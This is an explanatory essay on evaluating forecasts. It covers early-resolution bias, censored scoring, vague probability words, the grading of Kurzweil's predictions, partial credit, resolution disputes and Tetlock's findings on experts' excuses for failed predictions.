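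Lehmann also measured the bias on Metaculus, using 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 yes/no questions that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 of the questions (1.7%) had a scheduled end after that date, but including them raised the frequency of events at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. Metaculus already corrects for this bias in its public track record.

The remedy is to count a forecast only after its deadline has passed, even if the outcome is already known. One of the 35 questions was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. They captured it in August 2021, but the question should count only from September 2026, when questions with the same deadline can also resolve No.

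The bias is reversed for predictions that something will last. "This company will still exist in 2035" can be proved wrong early but can be proved right only in 2035, so every such prediction settled before then is a failure. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. A judge selecting resolved questions in 2025 could have found this one only with the answer No, because she would have turned 100 in 2026.

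Paleka and colleagues examined sets of past questions that researchers use to test AI forecasters. They compare the problem to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because the traveller couldn't yet grade a no. In two published sets, at least 3.8% and at least 10% of the questions had resolved early, so the grading date revealed the answer. They recommend using a question only if the judge could have verified every possible answer by the grading date, which covers both directions of the bias.

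### Rewarding forecasters as soon as the event happens

Early scoring can also change what forecasters say in the first place. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider forecasters who care more about a good score now than about one later. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening this year and a 20% chance of happening next year, so the honest forecast for the two years is 40%. The forecaster receives a Brier score as soon as the outcome is known. Only a success can be known this year, so an impatient forecaster gives successes extra weight. The best report is

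(p + re) ÷ (1 + re),

where p is the honest probability, e is the probability that the event comes early, and r is the extra weight on an early score. If this year's score matters one and a half times as much as next year's, r is 0.5 and the best report is about 45%.

Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect among 202 Metaculus forecasters who had answered both questions about events with a fixed date, such as elections, and questions about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. They left out questions whose deadlines hadn't passed, so surprisingly-early bias can't explain the results. According to their fitted model, events that happened 70% of the time had received forecasts of about 70% when the date was fixed and about 79% when the event could happen early.

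They think impatience is the cause, and they note that forecasts tended to be too low on questions where the event could be ruled out early but not confirmed early, as their theory predicts. This is good evidence that forecasters don't simply say yes too often. But forecasters may honestly expect too much change, which would lead them to overrate a government's chance of falling and underrate its chance of surviving. The evidence for a gap between the two kinds of question is therefore stronger than the evidence that impatience causes it.

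Forecasts that are too high can look well calibrated in an unfinished record, because successes are overrepresented among the early results.

Hoga and Lehmann discuss four remedies. A judge could increase later rewards to offset impatience, but would need to know how impatient each forecaster is. Correcting the forecasts afterwards requires similar knowledge. Abolishing rewards still leaves reputation as an incentive, which was enough to produce the effect on Metaculus. They prefer to hold back all scores until a fixed date, though few forecasters will care about a score due in 30 years. A deadline ladder, which asks about several fixed dates, helps with this.

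### What pending events can tell a judge

Statisticians call a record censored when some of its events have not happened yet but still may. Waiting for every deadline to pass before scoring avoids bias but ignores useful evidence. For example, if an event still hasn't happened after nine years, that counts against someone who was nearly sure it would happen in the first year.

Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, show that the Brier score is no longer proper under a common shortcut, which is to score only the cases whose outcomes are known. Their data came from KKBox, a music-streaming service, and ended on 29 January 2017. Suppose the question is whether a customer who joined in July 2016 will cancel within a year. A cancellation in August settles the question, but if the customer was still subscribed when the data ended, the answer is unknown. Among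 recent customers, the only cases left to score are therefore cancellations. As in the forecaster's dilemma, the score then favours a forecast of 100% for all of these customers.

Kvamme and Borgan's "administrative Brier score" counts a customer at the one-year mark only if the customer joined at least a year before the data ended. This is the same rule as Lehmann's, but from a different field. The score can also be calculated at one month, two months and so on, so that recent customers count toward the shorter periods.

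### Cutting both the forecast and the outcome off at the same date

*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) and *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) extend this to forecasts that give probabilities for a range of dates. Both build on a general result by de Punder and colleagues. The method is simple when the cut-off date is known.

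1. Choose a cut-off date, or horizon, without looking at which forecasts it favours.
2. Record any event that has not happened by the horizon as "not yet".
3. Add up all the probability that the forecast puts after the horizon, and treat the total as its probability of "not yet".
4. Apply a proper score to this shortened forecast and outcome.

Forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting their real probabilities, because the shortened forecast contains those probabilities for everything the judge can observe. Under the logarithmic score, the score for a pending event is the logarithm of the probability given to "not yet". Under the CRPS, the judge adds up the squared gaps only as far as the horizon.

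In the example of 100 events, if each forecast assumes a constant rate, the calibrated forecaster's 50% over ten years implies 13% over two years, and the other forecaster's 95% implies 45%. In the first two years, 13 events happened. The Brier scores at that point are 0.113 and 0.216, so the calibrated forecaster is ahead eight years before the deadline. But the judge is assuming the constant rate, and someone who says 95% might expect nearly all the events in the final year. Lehmann allows such an assumption when waiting is impractical, but would rather have forecasters give probabilities for each year from the start.

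On a deadline ladder, the method means scoring every deadline that has passed and none that hasn't. If an event happens in 2026, the answer to "by the end of 2030" is already yes, but the judge should still wait until that deadline passes to score it. The judge can't yet score the 2030 deadline for events that are still pending, so scoring it for this one would bring the bias back.

A published score called the survival-CRPS has this flaw. If the event happens before the horizon, the score covers the forecast at all later dates, including those after the horizon. If the event is still pending at the horizon, the score covers the forecast only up to that point. A forecaster therefore scores best by reporting honest probabilities up to the horizon and then jumping to 100%, because the jump improves the score if the event has happened and doesn't affect it if the event is still pending.

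### A test with imaginary forecasters

Taggart and colleagues tested these scores on 10,000 simulated products. Each product's time to failure was the sum of three random waits, averaging three months, two months and one month. Five forecasters gave probabilities for when it would fail:

- Lucy knew only how failure times vary overall.
- Muli also knew the first wait for each product.
- Hannah knew the first two waits and judged the third correctly.
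- Penny knew the same as Hannah but thought the third wait was half as long on average as it really was.
- Omar also knew the first two waits but thought the third was three times as long.

Hannah has the most information and uses it correctly, so a sound score should rank her first. The table gives average scores in months, where lower is better.

| Method | Lucy | Muli | Hannah | Penny | Omar |
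|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, every failure known | 1.374 | 0.949 | 0.495 | 0.576 | 1.001 |
| CRPS, only products that failed within 4 months | 1.749 | 0.841 | 0.315 | 0.237 | 1.127 |
| Survival-CRPS at 2 months | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| CRPS cut off at 6 months | 0.627 | 0.440 | 0.232 | 0.275 | 0.380 |
| CRPS cut off at 12 months | 1.339 | 0.920 | 0.479 | 0.558 | 0.943 |

Only about 21% of the products had failed by the fourth month. Scoring those products alone favours Penny, who always expects failure too soon, and so does the survival-CRPS. Cutting off both the forecast and the outcome at that month ranks Hannah first again.

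The ranking of the other forecasters can still depend on the horizon. Omar beats Muli at six months and loses narrowly at twelve, because Omar's extra knowledge helps most with early failures and his error about the third wait hurts his score more later. Both results are correct, since a score cut off at six months measures how useful the forecasts are for decisions about the first six months. Jonkers and colleagues state that two years of observations can't test a five-year probability without some assumption about the remaining three. Two forecasters who agree about every year up to 2026 must get the same score in 2026, even if they disagree widely about 2035.

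In medical studies, patients may drop out at different times, and a judge may not know how long a patient who had the event would otherwise have stayed, so the scores need weights. Jonkers and colleagues warn against calculating these weights from the forecast being tested, as one version of the scores in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* does. In four simulations with five candidate forecasts each, scores weighted this way sometimes ranked the true forecast second or last, whereas Jonkers and colleagues' own scores always ranked it first. Judges of public predictions can usually avoid the problem, because they know when each prediction was made and when they stopped checking.

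Some forecasters give only a single date. If it is the date by which they thought the event had an even chance of happening, a judge can cut off the scoring in the same way. If someone named the end of 2024 and the event is still pending at the end of 2026, the error so far is two years, and it will keep growing until the event happens. Someone who named 2030 has no error yet. Taggart and colleagues prove that no such method works for an average date, because the average depends on probabilities beyond the horizon. Two forecasts can give the same probabilities for every date up to 2026 and still have averages of 2030 and 2045.

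### "Pending" and "on track"

A judge should mark a prediction "pending" until its deadline, even if it has already come true, and report the number of pending predictions beside the score. But if the forecaster also gave probabilities for an earlier date, the judge can score those for all the events together once that date passes.

"On track" is a frequent verdict in interim scorecards of AI scenarios. If the forecaster named a milestone and a date for it, the judge can grade the milestone as a separate prediction. Otherwise "on track" is the judge's own forecast that the event will happen in time, and the original forecaster shouldn't get credit for it. The odds also change as time passes without the event. At a constant rate, a ten-year prediction that started at 50% has a 43% chance of coming true if it is still pending after two years, and 13% after eight.

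For a whole record, the useful comparison is between how many events the forecaster expected by now and how many have happened. Charles Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, an older analysis for the research group Rethink Priorities, shows how much this comparison can change the conclusion. Of 41 questions asking when an AI development would happen, seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the Metaculus community expected. On their own, those seven suggest that the community underestimated the speed of progress. Dillon also checked, for all 41 questions, how likely the community had thought each event was to happen by the time of his analysis.

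| Community's probability that it would have happened by then | Questions | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 5 | 2 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |

The community's probabilities for the first 11 questions imply an expected total of at least 5.75 events, and four happened. The community therefore no longer appears to have underestimated how many would happen. If anything, it expected these developments too soon, though the evidence is weak because one of the five most likely events may have happened without anyone resolving the question.

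### When old and new predictions differ in kind

Scoring only predictions whose deadlines have passed overrepresents old and short-range ones. Suppose a commentator made one-year predictions about elections until 2020 and has made ten-year predictions about technology since. In 2026, only the election predictions have reached their deadlines, so the score is a fair measure of how well the commentator predicts elections but not of how well they predict technology.

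Statisticians often try to correct for this by giving extra weight to completed cases that resemble the unfinished ones. Here there are no completed cases, because no ten-year technology prediction has reached its deadline. Even in the KKBox data, Kvamme and Borgan found that the usual weights could mislead. Over long periods, the weighted scores ranked a method trained on data that left out the pending customers, which therefore overestimated cancellations, above one that accounted for them. The administrative Brier score reversed that ranking.

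Pooling different kinds of question can make distant events seem easier to predict than near ones. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* analysed 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a public site where users record forecasts. Predictions less than a year ahead had an average Brier score of 0.162, and those more than five years ahead scored better, at 0.140, probably because the long-range questions were easier. The average over all questions can therefore be worse at short range even if forecasts of each event improve as it approaches.

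A judge should therefore score each kind of prediction separately and compare predictions at the same age. To find out whether a forecaster has improved, the judge could take predictions made in 2018 and in 2024 and score the probabilities for the first two years of each, once those two years have passed. The judge would have to wait until 2027 to score predictions made in 2025, including any that have already come true.

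## What if the wording does not settle whether the prediction came true?

Suppose a commentator wrote in 2020, "Electric cars will probably become widespread in the next few years, and petrol stations will start to close." Even a judge who has complete data on cars and petrol stations can't grade this, because the commentator didn't say how likely "probably" is, what share of cars counts as "widespread", or when "the next few years" end. The sentence also makes two claims, and perhaps only one came true.

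### How likely is "likely"?

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent had meant about 65%, but the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

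No attack came, so the estimate's Brier score is 0.04 if the board meant 20% and 0.64 if it meant 80%. The same problem arises when the event happens. On the eve of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called an invasion a "distinct possibility". *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* cites a survey in which people's readings of that phrase ranged from 21% to 84%, which would give Sullivan a score anywhere from 0.62 to 0.03.

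To remedy this, Kent made a table that tied a few phrases to numbers. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%, each with a margin of several points. He reserved "possible" for events whose odds analysts couldn't estimate, and he wanted to ban phrases like "serious possibility". Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the table gave language false precision. Kent admitted they had one good argument, that many readers would take the words loosely no matter how carefully analysts chose them.

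Readers do agree about some words. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. For "probably", the analysts' most common answer was 75%, and 90% of them were within ten points of it. For "possibly", their most common answer was 50%, but only 53% of them were within ten points of it. The policy officers, who read the analysts' reports, consistently gave lower probabilities than the analysts did.

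A much larger survey found a similar pattern. *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* (Kucharski) describes a 2026 online quiz in which more than 5,000 people put numbers on 19 phrases. The table uses percentiles that Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated from the answers. The range leaves out the lowest and highest tenth of answers, and the last two columns give the Brier scores at each end of the range.

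| Phrase | Median | Range | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% | 0.01 to 0.00 | 0.81 to 0.98 |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% | 0.16 to 0.02 | 0.36 to 0.72 |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% | 0.56 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.64 |
| Could happen | 40% | 15–60% | 0.72 to 0.16 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% | 0.90 to 0.49 | 0.00 to 0.09 |

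Participants disagreed most about the meaning of "realistic possibility", although British officials define it as 40–50%. They were volunteers, mostly British or American and well educated, so the general public may read these phrases differently.

A judge can reasonably treat "likely" as 75% and check whether using 60% or 85% would change the conclusion. "Could happen" is too vague to convert to a probability, and it is compatible with either outcome, so a pundit who uses it can claim credit if the event happens and avoid blame if it doesn't. A judge should count such a statement as neither a hit nor a miss.

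### Undefined thresholds and missing dates

Words for quantities are even vaguer. Forty per cent of Wark's respondents declined to put a number on "many", and the most common answer among the rest was "10 to 1,000". For "next few years", 34% chose two to five years, 30% two to four, and 19% two to three.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions show how much can depend on such words. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded the predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He had written that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct because people carried smartphones in their pockets and wore iPods on their sleeves. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, and he marked this "essentially correct", partly by counting a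 chip with several processing cores as several computers.

In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), the journalist John Rennie objects that such readings can leave almost nothing to predict. Kurzweil told an audience in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010. Rennie replies that if the spread of smartphones and tablets counts as computers disappearing, they had already disappeared when Kurzweil spoke, and some of his listeners were probably carrying such devices.

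Building on Rennie's argument, we can test a proposed reading by checking whether it would have made the prediction true on the day it was made. If so, the reading turns a prediction of change into a description of the present. Kurzweil's reading of "embedded in clothing" does badly on this test, because people already carried mobile phones with processors in their pockets in 1999.

A judge can also read a prediction too narrowly. Kurzweil predicted that most portable computers would not have keyboards. The original passage mentions devices that make phone calls and give directions, so he had good grounds for counting phones as portable computers, though weaker grounds for counting cameras and MP3 players. The prediction sounds false to a judge who thinks only of laptops.

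Dates can be vague even when a forecaster gives a year. Kurzweil argues that he specified his predictions by decade, so one that came true shortly after 2009 is still essentially correct. A judge who accepts this gives him a grace period. If a prediction has no date, as in "sooner or later", a judge who supplies a deadline is grading a prediction the forecaster didn't make.

### When only part of a prediction comes true

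Kurzweil also predicted that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) split this into two statements for an independent grading of the book that he organised. One assessor marked the first false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil credit for half of the prediction even though intelligent roads were not in use.

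A stricter grader could argue that a combined prediction should fail if any part of it fails. Armstrong first graded ten predictions himself, some of them several sentences long, and judged five at least partly true. A reader who graded the same ten, but required every part to be basically right, put the share that came true at 10–20%. The reader added that the share would have been higher if he had scored each sentence separately.

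The strict rule is right when the forecaster gives a probability for the whole combination, or when someone's plans depend on all of it. But it penalises forecasters for adding detail. If each of five independent claims has an 80% chance of being true, a forecaster who lists them separately can expect to get 80% right, while one who joins them with "and" has a 33% chance of being right.

Splitting a bundled prediction into parts creates the opposite problem, because a forecaster can raise the success rate by adding obvious claims. It can also count one mistake several times. If three claims depend on a fourth that fails, all four count as misses. A reasonable compromise is to score each part but give every bundle the same total weight. The judge has to decide what counts as a bundle before looking at the results.

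### What independent assessors made of Kurzweil

Armstrong split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers from two online forums. Nine people returned 531 verdicts on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), where 3 meant "cannot decide". Each graded the statements in a different random order, so even those who stopped early did not choose which ones they graded.

Armstrong told the assessors to imagine how someone in 1999 would have understood a word like "routinely", and to give ambiguous statements no benefit of the doubt. They were to judge only how accurate a statement was, even if it seemed trivial. He also allowed a two-year grace period, so anything true by 2011 counted.

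The nine volunteers judged 42% of the statements true or weakly true. Kurzweil's figure was more than twice as high.

| Graded by | Predictions counted | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Volunteers from the website Youtopia | 171 | 30% | 57% |

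The remaining verdicts were "partially correct" in Kurzweil's gradings and "cannot decide" in the others. Both of Kurzweil's high figures include predictions that he expected to come true within a few years. Without those predictions, the figures are 82% for January and 78% for October.

The Youtopia volunteers could choose which statements to grade, and nobody told them to ignore neighbouring statements. Most statements got only one verdict. Their lower figure may therefore reflect the different procedure as much as a different opinion of Kurzweil.

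Timing explains little of the gap between Kurzweil and the volunteers, because Armstrong had also allowed for predictions that came true late. The count of predictions in the same book rose from 108 to 147 to 172, which shows how much freedom a grader has before checking any results. The volunteers were also told to give no benefit of the doubt, which must have lowered their figure. Their figure is still the better guide to what a reader in 1999 would have learned from the book, because they tried to read it as that reader would have.

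Some of the disagreement may be about facts rather than wording. One of Armstrong's readers suggested that assessors might not know how far the latest technology had spread, while Kurzweil might overestimate its spread. He proposed showing the assessors Kurzweil's arguments and counting how many verdicts changed. If an assessor learns that a product was on sale in 2009 and still answers "false", the remaining dispute is about what the prediction meant.

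Dan Luu checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions and found 7% accurate, much lower than the 42% for Armstrong's set of statements. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they cover different sets of predictions.

### The predictions for 2019

In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise with the same book's predictions for 2019. He split them into 105 statements, and 34 assessors gave 3,078 verdicts. This time there was no grace period. Under the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, a prediction of a pandemic "in 2018" would be false or weakly false, while a prediction of one "around 2018" could be true.

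| True | Weakly true | Cannot decide | Weakly false | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12% | 10% | 15% | 50% |

The predictions for 2019 did worse than those for 2009, and differences in how assessors read the wording can't easily explain this. Counting every "cannot decide" as "true" would raise the 2019 figure only to 34%, below the 42% for 2009. The lack of a grace period could account for part of the difference. For instance, the assessors had to ignore the COVID-19 pandemic, which soon moved most teaching and many meetings online.

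Armstrong measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the verdicts on each statement. This is 0 if everyone agrees, about 1.4 if the verdicts are spread evenly over the five options, and 2 if half the assessors say "true" and half say "false". The average was 0.97, so the assessors agreed only moderately. They were unanimous on five statements, all false and all about virtual reality or similar technology.

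The assessors disagreed most about the statement that computation is everywhere, so a student's lack of a computer "is rarely an issue". Their ratings of it had a standard deviation of 1.7. Assessors could agree about how many students had computers and still disagree about what counts as "rarely". They gave their highest rating to the statement that a human underclass would continue to exist. Armstrong defended this as a real prediction because many people in 1999 expected utopian changes, but it provides little evidence that Kurzweil foresaw new technology.

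### How partial credit changes the headline

A judge can give partial credit to a prediction that was nearly correct. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of artificial intelligence, ends each edition with predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later as hits, partials or misses. A partial had the right direction but failed a condition. For example, it may have named the right trend but the wrong company, or set a threshold that events approached but didn't reach. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, the report counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses.

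The report publishes two success rates, 48% if partly correct predictions count as zero and 57% if they count as half. Counting them as fully correct would give 67%.

| Credit for a partial | Predictions from 2018–2024 | Predictions from 2025 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 20% | 48% |
| Half | 59% | 45% | 57% |
| Full | 66% | 70% | 67% |

Five of the ten predictions from 2025 were partials, so how that year compares with the others depends almost entirely on how much credit partials get. 2025 was the worst year in the record if they get none, and as good as 2023 and 2024 if they get full credit.

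The forecasters grade their own predictions and advise readers to treat the partials with suspicion. They never edit the original wording and publish a reason for every verdict, so a sceptical reader can regrade the 13 partials without repeating the whole exercise.

Half credit causes a further problem when forecasters state probabilities. Suppose a forecaster thinks a prediction has a 60% chance of being a hit, a 20% chance of being a partial and a 20% chance of being a miss. If the judge codes a partial as 0.5 in the Brier score, the forecaster will score better on average by reporting the expected credit, 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 70%, than by honestly reporting the 60% chance of a hit. It is better to ask separate yes/no questions, such as whether a company will spend $500 million on training one model and whether it will spend $1 billion.

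### Better criteria and better judges

The best time to remove vagueness is before the outcome is known. For the electric car prediction, the question might be whether battery-electric cars will make up at least 30% of new cars registered in the European Union in 2025, according to the first full-year figures from the manufacturers' association. This sets a threshold, period, place and source, but the question also needs a rule for what happens if the source stops publishing.

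For an old prediction, the judge can still write the criteria before checking the facts. Ideally, someone who doesn't know the outcome would write them, using only the original text and what its words meant at the time. Finding such a person is difficult for a famous event but practical for an obscure sales figure.

Several judges should grade the record independently. Where possible, they shouldn't know who made the predictions or how the forecaster graded them. It also helps to give some judges the opposite statement, such as "most portable computers have keyboards". If most judges accept whichever version they receive, the wording is too vague to grade. Reversed statements also reveal which judges misread the scale, a risk one reader raised before the 2019 grading.

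The published result should include how often the judges agreed, corrected for chance agreement. Suppose two judges each mark 80% of statements false. If they picked those statements at random, they would still agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 84%, they are halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so Cohen's kappa, which measures this fraction, is 0.5. A high kappa doesn't show that the judges are right, because people recruited from the same forum may share the same mistakes.

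The judge should also publish the score under a strict reading and a generous one. Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 score 42% if "cannot decide" counts as a failure and 54% if it counts as a success. Neither is close to 86%, so the undecided statements don't change that conclusion. Leaving them out gives 48%, but doing so routinely would reward forecasters for being vague whenever they are unsure, so the judge should report the share of undecided statements with the score.

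### Fixed rules or a judge's discretion?

Even a carefully worded question may not cover what happens. *Systematizing Epistemics* compares two ways of handling this, both taken from accounting. With rules, the organisers try to cover every case in advance; with principles, they state what the question is for and let someone decide the details later. Rules are more predictable and require less trust in the judge, but applying them can settle a different question from the one people wanted answered. A question about COVID-19 cases in early 2020, for example, could turn into one about how fast governments could supply tests.

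Written rules can still leave room for dispute about whether a prediction came true. In 2025, traders on the prediction market Polymarket bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. The rules relied on "a consensus of credible reporting" but didn't define a suit. In June, Zelensky attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which many news outlets called a suit. Polymarket leaves disputed questions to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who decided the answer was no. Nothing prevented voters from betting on the question themselves.

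In the other case, Polymarket had defined its key term. Its question on whether the United States would invade Venezuela required a military offensive "intended to establish control" over some part of the country. In January 2026, American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and flew him out, and President Trump said the United States would "run" Venezuela. Polymarket ruled that the raid didn't qualify on its own. Some traders were furious, but the ruling is defensible because the definition excluded a raid that wasn't meant to take territory. With "invade" defined, the argument was about what the American government intended, which is hard to observe.

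*Systematizing Epistemics* recommends naming the final decision-maker in advance and using the question's purpose to settle ambiguous wording. In the comments, its author adds that purpose shouldn't override clear wording. A commenter replies that wording that is clear to one person is often unclear to another, so this approach is hard to use outside a small group of like-minded people. He had become less comfortable using Polymarket after it, in his view, changed the criteria of a market on the US election.

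When strangers have money or prizes at stake, detailed rules and a neutral decision-maker seem worth the occasional absurd result. A judge reviewing a commentator's old articles has no such rules and must rely more on principle, but should still write down how to interpret words like "widespread" before grading and apply the same interpretation to every forecaster being compared.

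## When is "right, but too early" a fair defence?

A forecaster can admit that a prediction failed and still maintain that the reasoning was sound. Someone who predicted a recession for 2025 may say in 2026, "I was right, but too early." This is sometimes true, but anyone whose prediction hasn't come true yet can say it, so a judge needs a way to tell when the defence deserves credit.

Much of the evidence on how forecasters use such excuses comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He spent about two decades collecting experts' predictions and their explanations for the ones that failed, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

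### Tetlock's study of political experts

Tetlock became interested in the subject in the 1980s, when he watched American political advisers explain away their failure to foresee Mikhail Gorbachev's rise and the Soviet collapse. According to a summary of his talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007), he called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", meaning that the advisers kept their theories whatever happened.

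Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. A typical participant had a doctorate and 12 years' experience. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, report that by 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts from them, on subjects inside and outside their specialities. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, the usual question offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position. The expert rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10.

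The experts barely beat a "chimp", Tetlock's name for a forecaster who gives each outcome a probability of one third. They did about as well as educated people from other fields and much better than Berkeley undergraduates. But they did worse than simple rules that projected the recent past forward, and worse still than statistical models.

Overconfidence helps explain why knowledgeable people can score so badly. On Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, the chimp always scores 0.67. An expert who gives one outcome 80% and the others 10% each scores 0.06 when right and 1.46 when wrong, so they must be right 57% of the time to beat the chimp. An expert who is right half the time knows something, because guessing would succeed only a third of the time, but still scores 0.76, worse than the chimp. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview by Knowledge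 at Wharton, Tetlock says that events to which the experts gave 90% happened about 70% of the time.

Tetlock found that style of thinking predicted how well people forecast better than experience or political leaning, which predicted little. He used Isaiah Berlin's labels: hedgehogs explain most events with one big idea, while foxes combine many smaller ideas and doubt all of them. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs, though they still did worse than the statistical models. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own fields, and they predicted change too often. In a later forecasting tournament, the best forecasters also had more open-minded styles of thinking, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

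### Was the test fair to experts?

The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *Tackling Tetlock* that Tetlock's study left out questions on which experts agree. Tetlock avoided questions that participants would find "dumb", which experts answer easily but other people may get wrong. Caplan accepts that experts are overconfident about controversial questions but denies that the study discredits experts' core findings.

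Collins agrees that hard questions with only three sensible answers help the chimp, but he says the better comparison is with the simple rules, which outperformed the experts on the same questions. This seems right for anyone deciding whose forecasts to use, although it doesn't answer Caplan's point about settled knowledge. Collins also considers the excuse that the experts had little at stake in the survey and probably answered without much thought. That doesn't explain why they did no better in their own fields, where they might have had a model ready.

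Bueno de Mesquita (2010) makes a different objection. He argues that expertise consists of knowing many facts about a subject, and that nobody should have expected it to include foresight. Tetlock partly agrees. He told Knowledge at Wharton that experts are very good at asking questions and imagining possible futures, but he complains that they often act as if they were good at forecasting too.

Tschoegl and Armstrong defend hedgehogs. When Tschoegl worked as an economist in Tokyo, his clients consulted several forecasters to learn the range of plausible outcomes as well as the most likely one. A hedgehog who moved towards the consensus would have been no use to them. Tetlock's data partly support this defence. The average of the foxes' forecasts beat about 70% of individual foxes, while the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors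 partly cancelled out. But this is a reason to consult several hedgehogs, and it doesn't support a single hedgehog's claim to have been right too early.

### What experts said after a miss

Tetlock found seven kinds of excuse, which he called belief-system defences. LeCompte lists them in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review with the same title as Tetlock's book. The examples here use an imaginary forecaster who predicted a recession this year.

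| Defence | What the forecaster might say |
|---|---|
| The test was invalid | "I meant if interest rates rose sharply, and they didn't." |
| An outside shock | "Nobody could have foreseen the government's rescue package." |
| It almost happened | "Growth fell to 0.1%." |
| Off on timing | "The recession is still coming." |
| The future is unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast an economy." |
| The right mistake | "A false alarm was better than no warning." |
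| Bad luck | "I said 80%, and the other 20% came up." |

Any of these defences can be true. Bad luck is the easiest to check, because a long record shows whether the forecaster is well calibrated. It is awkward for forecasters to claim that the future is unpredictable, because they had just predicted it. Collins notes that experts who were confident in their forecasting at the start of the study sounded sceptical of forecasting altogether by the end.

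Tetlock also measured how much experts' confidence in their own theories changed after each outcome, and compared this with the change that Bayes' theorem required, given the odds they had stated beforehand. After a failed forecast, foxes made 59% of the required change and hedgehogs made 19%. After a successful one, foxes made 60% and hedgehogs 80%.

Suppose a forecaster is 70% sure of a theory, and the predicted event has an 80% chance if the theory is true and a 30% chance if it is false. If the event happens, confidence should rise to 86%. If it doesn't, confidence should fall to 40%. After one success followed by one failure, it should be 64%. A fox who updated at Tetlock's average rates would also end at 64%, but a hedgehog would end at 78%, more confident than at the start.

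Hedgehogs used the defences more than foxes did, partly because they had more serious misses to explain. Tetlock gave both groups partial credit for claimed near misses, which narrowed the gap between their scores but closed it only when the credit was implausibly generous. Adjusting for question difficulty didn't close it.

### Accepting near misses selectively

A near miss can count in a forecaster's favour. In Quebec's 1995 referendum, 49.4% of voters supported separation. Someone who had predicted that Canada would break up was wrong, but less badly wrong than if only 20% had voted to separate. If the forecaster also predicted the vote share, a judge can take this into account by scoring that prediction.

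The defence becomes suspect when forecasters accept only the near misses that suit them. Tetlock's 1998 paper *Close Call Counterfactuals and Belief System Defenses* reports two studies of professional observers of world politics. A close-call counterfactual is a claim that history nearly took a different course. In the first study, experts tended to reject such claims when they undermined a theory the experts favoured. In the second, experts whose forecasts had failed tended to accept such claims when they made the forecast look nearly right. Both tendencies were stronger among people with a strong need for simple, definite answers.

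Both judgments could be correct in a particular case, since some events really do come closer to happening than others. But experts weighing only the historical evidence would have believed in near misses equally often whether or not they helped their own theories. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock found the same double standard towards other people. Experts asked him not to count near misses against them, but hardly any asked him to do the same for a rival.

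Imagining near misses in detail can also make them seem more likely than they were. In another of Tetlock's exercises, experts first gave probabilities for whether Canada would break up, and these added up to 100%. They then gave probabilities for more detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and economic downturns. These totals averaged 158%, and 209% among the foxes. An open-minded judge should therefore be wary of being persuaded by the detail in a long account of how a predicted event nearly happened.

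### How people remember their own forecasts

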